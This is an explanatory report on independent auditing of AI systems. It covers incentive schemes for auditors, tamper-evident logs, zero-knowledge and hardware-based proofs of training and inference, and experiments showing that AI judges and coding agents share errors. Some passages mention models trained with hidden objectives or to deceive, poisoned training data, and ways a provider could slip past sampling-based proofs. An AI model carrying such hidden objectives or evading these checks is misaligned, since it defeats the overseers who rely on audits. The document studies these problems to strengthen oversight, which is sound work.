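The dilemma is worst for deliberate misconduct, which good auditing can deter almost entirely. Accidents such as mislabelled data will keep happening however careful the auditors are, so there is usually some reason to look for them. An auditor who has searched for hidden objectives for months without finding one has much less reason to continue.

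### Planted faults

Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed offering checkers a bounty for finding errors, and occasionally paying the party doing the work to submit a wrong answer so that there are errors to find. They rejected a bounty alone because it attracts nobody who expects to find no errors, and payment just for checking because it gives people no reason to check properly. For AI audits, an organisation that oversees the auditors could plant faults and penalise any auditor who misses one.

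Let s be the share of cases with a planted fault, d the chance that a diligent auditor detects it, F the penalty for a miss and c the cost of looking. An auditor who doesn't look misses every planted fault and pays sF per case on average. A diligent auditor pays c plus s(1 − d)F, because even they miss some. Diligence pays if

s × d × F ≥ c

With a cost of 10, a penalty of 200 and a detection rate of 80%, s must be at least 10/160, or 6.25%. This minimum holds however rare real faults are. The penalty also discourages free-riding, because each auditor is penalized for their own misses regardless of what the others find.

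With a higher penalty, fewer planted faults would be needed. At F = 2,000, planting a fault in about one case in 160 would be enough. But diligent auditors also pay for the faults they miss, and the penalty can't exceed what an auditor is able to pay. At the original penalty, a diligent auditor loses an average of 2.5 per case, so the fee has to be at least 12.5 to cover the work and the penalties. Auditors must also be charged for false alarms, or they could avoid every penalty by flagging everything without looking.

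Auditors must not be able to find planted faults without doing the checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system, because large prizes tempt people to look for such shortcuts. The errors have to look random, and those who know about them need a reason not to tell. In an AI audit, the auditee should therefore not know where the faults are if it might warn the auditors. But someone has to keep poisoned examples planted in training data out of the real model.

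Planted faults can show whether auditors are paying attention, but whoever plants them can use only kinds they already know about. Auditors who share a blind spot could find every planted fault and still miss every fault in that blind spot. The incentive could even make auditing worse if auditors learn which kinds tend to be planted and stop looking for anything else.

### Paying auditors by comparing their reports

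When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer can still compare the auditors' reports. Peer prediction methods pay each participant according to how their report relates to other people's. The simplest version pays two auditors whenever they agree.

Paying auditors when they agree with each other is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1% of cases contain a fault, two auditors who always report "no fault" agree every time, while two who check each case, independently miss 20% of faults and raise no false alarms agree on 99.7% of cases. The auditors who check therefore earn slightly less for more work.

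It also rewards shared errors. In the earlier example, each auditor misses 55.6% of hard faults. An auditor who finds one and expects a colleague to report honestly has a 44% chance of matching that colleague by reporting it and a 56% chance by staying silent. If the colleague can't see the fault at all, reporting it never produces a match.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for checking add-ons that give language models new abilities. Twenty auditors vote on each add-on, and those on the losing side forfeit part of a deposit and some of their reputation. The paper finds that honest voting is the best strategy, but assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and that their verdict is correct. If those 19 all missed the same fault, the scheme would punish the one auditor who saw it.

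More sophisticated versions pay only for agreement beyond what would have occurred anyway. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one that pays 1 for a match and subtracts the rate at which the two people's reports would match on unrelated cases. Auditors who always report "no fault" earn nothing. Perfect auditors earn an average of 0.5 per case if half the cases contain a fault, but only 0.02 if 1% do, so the payments have to be much larger when faults are rare.

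Gao and colleagues also show that people can coordinate on something easy to observe. Students grading essays could base their marks on length, and auditors could flag whichever systems have the thinnest documentation. The auditors' reports would vary from case to case and agree closely, but would contain no information about safety. Gao and colleagues prove that if a method relies only on participants' reports, and is designed without knowing how the underlying information is distributed, it cannot guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium for everyone.

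Evidence from paid participants is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers quickly settled on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than workers who had no incentive to tell the truth.

Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted evaluator examine a random sample of cases. Participants earn more for matching the evaluator on those cases and receive a fixed payment for the rest. This scheme gives stronger guarantees than combining such checks with peer prediction, and it needs fewer checks. Unlike planted faults, a random sample can reveal kinds of fault that nobody anticipated, if the evaluator can recognise them.

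Zhao and colleagues combine planted faults with peer prediction for two checkers. They set the payments to cover the costs of a checker who looks and reports honestly, while a checker who reports without looking can't expect to profit. This guarantee holds only if the other checker is honest. In their worked example, half of the stages to be checked contain a planted item, far more than in the 6.25% calculation.

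Peer prediction may suit AI auditors better than human ones, because an overseer can compare many models' answers with little effort. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a method in which one model predicts a second model's answer, first without and then with a third model's answer. The third model scores well if its answer improves the prediction. Using these scores to retrain a model that had been taught to deceive restored most of its lost truthfulness, although the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

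The guarantee requires that the models share the same prior beliefs, or that there are many of them with varied beliefs drawn from the same population. Even then, it means only that models do best by reporting what they believe. If they all hold the same false belief, their honest reports will repeat it.

### Who should pay, choose and license auditors

Most reform proposals try to stop the auditee from rewarding a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, and a levy on the whole industry. They think even a small levy could pay for much more auditing, but they recommend none of these options because there is too little evidence on how well they work.

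Pooled funding removes V from the first calculation only if the auditee also loses the power to choose its auditor. Raji and colleagues therefore treat independence in selection and in payment as separate requirements. Random assignment meets the first, and a trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, combined it with payment from a central pool. AI evaluators are more specialised than environmental auditors. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Random assignment would have to be limited to auditors with the right expertise, and some fields may have very few. A fixed fee from a pool also gives auditors no reason to look hard, so it would need to be combined with planted faults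 or repeat checks.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposes bounties for outsiders who find bias or safety problems in released systems, modelled on those that software companies pay for security flaws. Twitter offered one in 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Bounties bring in people whom the developer didn't choose and who may look in unexpected places. But they are subject to the verifier's dilemma, since few people will spend months searching for a fault that probably isn't there. Avin and colleagues also stress that developers who offer bounties still have a duty to find problems before release.

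Liability would raise L, the penalty for concealment, but it works only if the fault comes to light and someone can show that the auditor should have reported it. Even then, a small auditing firm can't pay damages on the scale of a major disaster. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural employers of auditors, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer also has little financial reason to look for harms that its policy doesn't cover, or to care how far a loss would exceed the policy's limit.

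*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license regulators that could show they achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods of checking. Hadfield and Clark (Clark works for Anthropic) accept that this will not suit every situation.

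Auditees would still choose and pay their regulators, so regulators might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing whether regulators achieve the required outcomes. That is easier for fraud rates than for rare disasters, because even a lax regulator could go years without a disaster.

Similar ideas have reached legislatures. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom (2026). According to Stan, the bill is meant to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would also create a framework for third-party verification. Fathom called it the most complete federal framework yet.

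Whether such verifiers work could depend on how the government pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies see how much effort a regulator makes before deciding how safely to behave. In this model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, because companies behave safely when they face a diligent regulator, who then catches nobody and can't recover the cost of the effort. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

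This depends heavily on the government. Suppose that good detection costs a regulator 1, the payment is 2, and companies behave unsafely only under a bad regulator. A good regulator then earns 1, while a bad one earns 2 if the government doesn't notice and nothing if it does, so being good pays only if the government discovers more than half of the failures. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the job of discovering them to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

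## Working systems: logs and proofs that many parties can check

An auditor can check only what the auditee lets them see. Giving five auditors the training data and weights creates five more copies that someone could steal or leak, so a company may admit one auditor and refuse the other four. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because an auditee that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods fail to protect both sides, and protect evaluators especially poorly.

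*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual ways around this problem. A developer could release everything needed to repeat the training, but that would reveal the secrets. The two sides could appoint a third party they both trust, but often there isn't one. Several parties could also compute the result jointly without showing one another their inputs, but the paper estimates that training even an eight-layer image model this way could require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

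In the systems in this section, the auditee instead publishes a short code that commits it to the exact contents of what it holds, then proves statements about those contents to anyone who wants to check.

### How an append-only log works

The short code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditee that publishes the hash of a dataset has therefore committed to that dataset. It can't substitute another one later without a mismatch, yet the hash doesn't reveal the data. (If outsiders might guess the contents, the auditee adds a secret random number before hashing, so that they can't test their guesses.)

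A log needs one code for many entries, and usually gets it from a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. Suppose an auditee has logged eight events, such as new model versions and changes to the training data. It hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. Repeating this gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and then a single hash, the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

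To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the auditee sends the auditor three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃ and then computes

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, the proof needs thirty hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

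A consistency proof shows that the auditee has only added entries. Suppose the log had six entries when an auditor last saw its root, and now has eight. The old root was H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆). The auditee sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the auditor checks that the first two give the old root and that all three give the new one, H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)). If the auditee had altered entry 2, h₁₂₃₄ would be different, and the auditee could not find hashes that produce both roots.

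An auditee could still keep two logs, one of which omits an embarrassing model version, and show them to different auditors. Each log would pass every check described so far. For auditors to detect this, the auditee has to sign each root together with the number of entries, and they have to compare the signed roots. If two signed roots for eight entries differ, the signatures prove that the auditee kept two logs. If one auditor has a root for six entries and the other a root for eight, they ask for a consistency proof. Two logs that have diverged can never be merged, so to hide the second log, the auditee would have to keep these auditors from comparing roots for as long as the logs exist. The auditors therefore need a communication channel that the auditee doesn't control.

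These checks don't show whether the auditee logged everything it should have. If the auditee leaves an event out of the only log, every auditor sees the same incomplete record and their root hashes still match.

### The precedent: Certificate Transparency

The web has used such logs on a large scale for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a site, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority the browser trusts can issue one for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Someone then used the certificate to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, and published a technical standard for it in 2013.

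Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and Sectigo have all run logs, and the last three are also certificate authorities. An authority submits a certificate to several logs, and each operator returns a signed promise to add it, normally within 24 hours. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. Anyone can act as a monitor by downloading a log's entries, recomputing the root and looking for wrongly issued certificates. Some companies run monitors that alert site owners when a certificate for their site appears.

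In the best-known case, Google noticed in the logs in September 2015 that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. After further violations came to light in 2017, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

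Monitors have also caught faults in the logs. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one of DigiCert's logs, so an entry no longer matched the root DigiCert had signed. A monitor noticed the mismatch. DigiCert could not repair the log, because nobody can produce an entry to fit a given hash.

A public record helps only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitoring service, yet it learned of them only in September 2025. Cloudflare said its system had failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and that its alerts were generally too noisy.

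Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by making unlogged certificates useless, since Chrome rejects them. An AI developer's customers could do something similar by refusing replies from any model version that isn't in the log. But no customer depends on a secret training run or on a model the developer uses only internally, so nobody can refuse it. Detecting these requires other evidence, such as the monitoring of computing use that Brundage and colleagues require at AAL-3.

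### Proving what a model learned from

Anyone can read a certificate in a public log, but an AI developer would log mostly hashes of secret material, so auditors also need proof of what was hashed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. An honest developer should nearly always pass, and one who names the wrong dataset should nearly always fail.

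In their version, the developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in order, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor repeats the training between only a few pairs of checkpoints, because a government that repeated every developer's whole run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The auditor then checks whether the resulting weights are nearly the same as those in the transcript. Small differences are normal because the hardware introduces noise.

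A cheaper test covers the rest. A model predicts examples better when it has just trained on them, an effect that Choi and colleagues measure for an example d as

memorisation of d = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. For each stretch of data, memorisation should jump at the very next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. The test also limits how much data a developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of unseen examples fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for unseen examples. If only 3% of the examples in a stretch fall that low, the developer skipped at most about 30% of them.

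A developer might also work backwards from the finished model, by choosing starting weights close to the final ones or doctoring the data to steer training towards them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to a random seed beforehand, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they have no mathematical guarantee, and the auditor sees all the data and weights. They are also almost certain to miss a change to only a few examples. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and an auditor repeats ten at random. If 100 stretches are fake, the auditor has a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. Five auditors who each choose their own ten would raise that to over 99%. If only one stretch is fake, all five together have a 5% chance of checking it. Extra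 auditors therefore help much more against widespread lying about the data than against a small poisoned batch.

The more recent *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of training for language models that keeps the data secret as well as the weights. It tests the proof on models with about 100 times as many parameters as the largest earlier system in its comparison. The proof covers a single pass through the model and doesn't retrace the training steps, so it requires the same amount of computation however long the training took.

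### Auditing a model without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used such proofs to build a complete audit system, ZKAudit. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and weights, with a proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor then sends an audit function, a program that computes an answer from the data and weights. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that the answer came from running that program on the committed data and weights.

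Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, so any number of auditors can use the same set of proofs. Auditors can also send their own functions, which lets them ask different questions without anyone making another copy of the model. However, the information revealed by the answers accumulates, and a developer may refuse a function that would reveal too much.

Producing the proofs is the expensive part. Proving a single training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds, even for MobileNets, which are classifiers with only a few million parameters. One audit tested whether a film recommender was suppressing particular titles, and cost between $0.42 and $10.59 depending on the precision required. Another compared 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work and cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and involved training the recommender twice to see how changed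 inputs would affect its recommendations. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The proofs reveal the model's architecture, and they don't protect against poisoned data, since a developer can produce a valid proof that it trained on a poisoned dataset.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where auditors want evidence they can recheck later and don't want to trust anyone's hardware. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommends proving only a sample. If the parties are willing to trust a chip maker, it recommends secure hardware instead.

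Secure hardware keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware to let a developer and an auditor test a model without revealing the model or the test to each other. After both check the attestation, the developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers. The hardware runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer can ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash as the one in the log.

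The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, inside Amazon's secure hardware. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It was also about 110 times slower. The difference was mostly because the secure hardware had no GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an audit result for one version may not hold for the other.

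Anthropic has been working with the company Pattern Labs to research similar protection for its models and its users' data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the approach to individual decisions, so that an applicant or an appeals board could check how an AI system had assessed a proposal. The paper appeared in April 2026 and described zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two groups had produced cryptographic proofs for models of that size and larger.

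### Proving which model gave an answer

Evaluating a model is of little use if customers get a different one. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, participants were particularly interested in proving which version of a model is running, because auditors could then tell whether earlier test results still apply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with replies on their way to the user.

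Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and several academic partners built FlashProve to detect this. The provider commits to a model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model generated the output. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. This makes the proofs practical, because the work of producing them depends mainly on the parameters in use.

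*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai. The table compares the two systems using figures from *Sable*, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
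| Hardware | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
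| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. He recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public, because its proofs leak information about the weights. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

The two also differ in how much each proof covers. Sable checks every token of the reply, any random sampling, and whether the reply ended where it should have. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation, though it has an option to check a whole reply against a looser standard. Two good models often produce the same next token, so checking one token gives only weak evidence that no other model was substituted, though the evidence would build up over many requests.

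Both systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, but commercial services normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different hardware. The whole-number version's top token differed from the 16-bit model's in 7% to 9% of positions for FlashProve and 14% for Sable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an honest provider running the ordinary version would therefore sometimes be unable to produce a proof. To produce proofs reliably, the provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version.

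Song's own system leaves the service unchanged. It records intermediate results while the model runs, then proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within normal rounding. With the default settings, it is designed to catch providers who get at least half of the computation wrong. If half of the calculations are bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. But a provider who skips slightly less than half of the work, or replaces slightly less than half of the tokens, may pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes proving take 6.6 times as much work. Song reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and says that part of the argument that the system preserves secrecy is unfinished.

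Few providers would prove every reply at 72 times the normal cost, but a provider that also logs its replies can prove just a random sample. Suppose it answers a million requests a day and logs a hash of each reply as it sends it. Auditors then pick 1,000 replies at random, and the provider has to prove those. This adds about 7% to its GPU costs. If someone had tampered with 1% of the replies, the auditors would almost certainly pick at least one of them. If someone had tampered with only ten replies, the chance of picking one would be 1%. The provider must log the replies before it learns which ones the auditors will pick, or it could run the right model only for those.

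A harmful reply can have a valid proof. If training gave the model a hidden objective, that objective is part of the weights the provider committed to, and every proof will confirm that those weights produced the answer. Someone has to examine the model to find the objective, as auditors have done in experiments. The proof then shows that the auditors' findings apply to the model in use.

### When every auditor relies on the same proof

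A proof that anyone can check removes many ways for auditors to go wrong, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake. If the proof system has a bug that allows false proofs, all auditors who run the same checking program will accept them.

In 2019 the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, disclosed that one of its cryptographers had found a flaw in a proof system that experts had been reading about since 2014. Anyone who knew of the flaw could have created coins from nothing, and every computer on the network would have accepted them. The company had fixed the flaw in 2018 and saw no sign that anyone had used it.

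FlashProve's developers have tried to guard against such flaws. They proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand. And because both verifiers implement the same protocol, they could both accept the same false claim if the Lean definitions leave out something important.

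Developers can also test a proof system by planting faults in it, but only kinds they already know about. Song tried 14 kinds of cheating on one version of FlashProve-Next and reports that it passed every test.

Using two different systems would protect against a flaw in either, but can make secrecy harder to maintain. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on secure hardware from several makers, and warn that the model leaks if any one maker's hardware fails. If attackers had a 5% chance of breaking each maker's hardware, independently of the other, using two makers would cut the chance of an undetected forgery from 5% to 0.25% but raise the chance of a leak to almost 10%. An embedded evaluator could provide a different kind of check by rerunning a few logged requests on the weights themselves, without another copy of the model leaving the building. This could catch a false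 proof that every outside verifier had accepted.

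## Experiments: do different checkers make the same mistakes?

Theory can show how much harm correlated errors do, but not how strongly real checkers' errors correlate. Researchers measure this by giving several people or AI systems the same problems, with known answers, and counting how often they fail together. Few of these experiments involve auditors, since most were done with programmers, or with AI models answering test questions.

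### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

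Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the expected number was 127, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 cases, and a program written 3,000 miles away in California failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have shared any.

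About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Two programs with this mistake failed different numbers of times, 231 and 37, because the rest of their code differed, but the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that failures coincide because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

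Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that a casual classroom process had produced the shared faults and that rigorous development would have removed most of them. In their own study of six programs, identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had not published the data needed to test for this. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The reply gives only one side of the dispute. In a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk,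 one of whom was among the critics, still described fault correlation as a "debatable topic".

Neither side showed that extra versions are useless. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average program failed in 0.07% of cases, and groups of three that decided by majority failed in 0.004%. The groups failed about 17 times less often, but they would have failed some 600 times less often if the programs' failures had been independent.

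### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and got 48 programs that passed the initial tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are not always the same. Even among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

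Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes errors that only one member of a group makes, but not errors that two of the three share.

A larger study suggests that varying the model helps more than varying the programming language or the style of instruction. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Majority voting among five programs raised the rate of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model,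 but only to 37% when they were in the same language and to 42% when they came from the same style of instruction.

An auditor who runs the same AI model five times with differently worded instructions should therefore expect little extra protection. Using different models helps more, but how much depends on which models are combined. With the two models whose failures overlapped least, voting captured 69% of the possible improvement. Yet no combination did better than the strongest model alone, because the weaker models' votes reduced performance about as much as their variety improved it.

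### Wrong answers that language models share

Checking work is a different task from producing it, so the overlap in programmers' mistakes may not carry over to checkers. A simpler test is to ask many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the corresponding figures were 60% and 33%.

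Part of the excess comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would pick the same ones more often than chance. Model characteristics also mattered. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8.

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. For the second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated from a fitted statistical model that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74%. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so they don't necessarily make more joint errors in total.

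Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error because accurate models agree mostly on correct answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They also describe a measure that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, which adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that pick the same answer count as less similar if one of them gave another answer almost the same probability. With this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

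Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. An AI auditor that resembles the model it audits could overrate it in the same way.

These agreement rates can't be used directly to calculate how many faults two auditors would both miss. If the only verdicts are "fault" and "no fault", two auditors who are both wrong about a case always agree, so the calculation has to be based on how often they are wrong about the same case.

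### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured that overlap for the nine AI judges mentioned earlier, which came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

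Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on two other tasks: choosing the more plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two chatbot replies (RewardBench).

| Test | Accuracy of majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent | Effective votes, nine AI judges | Effective votes, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
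| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 | not measured |

The fourth column already roughly accounts for some items being harder than others. Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then simulated independent judges, giving each one a real judge's error rates at every level. Sorting the items more finely explained a little more of the gap, but most of it remained.

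Cleverer ways of combining the votes did little to close the gap. One method inferred each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another gave more weight to judges that had done well on items with known answers, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any test. A third method, which accounted for correlations between judges, closed about 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

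Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

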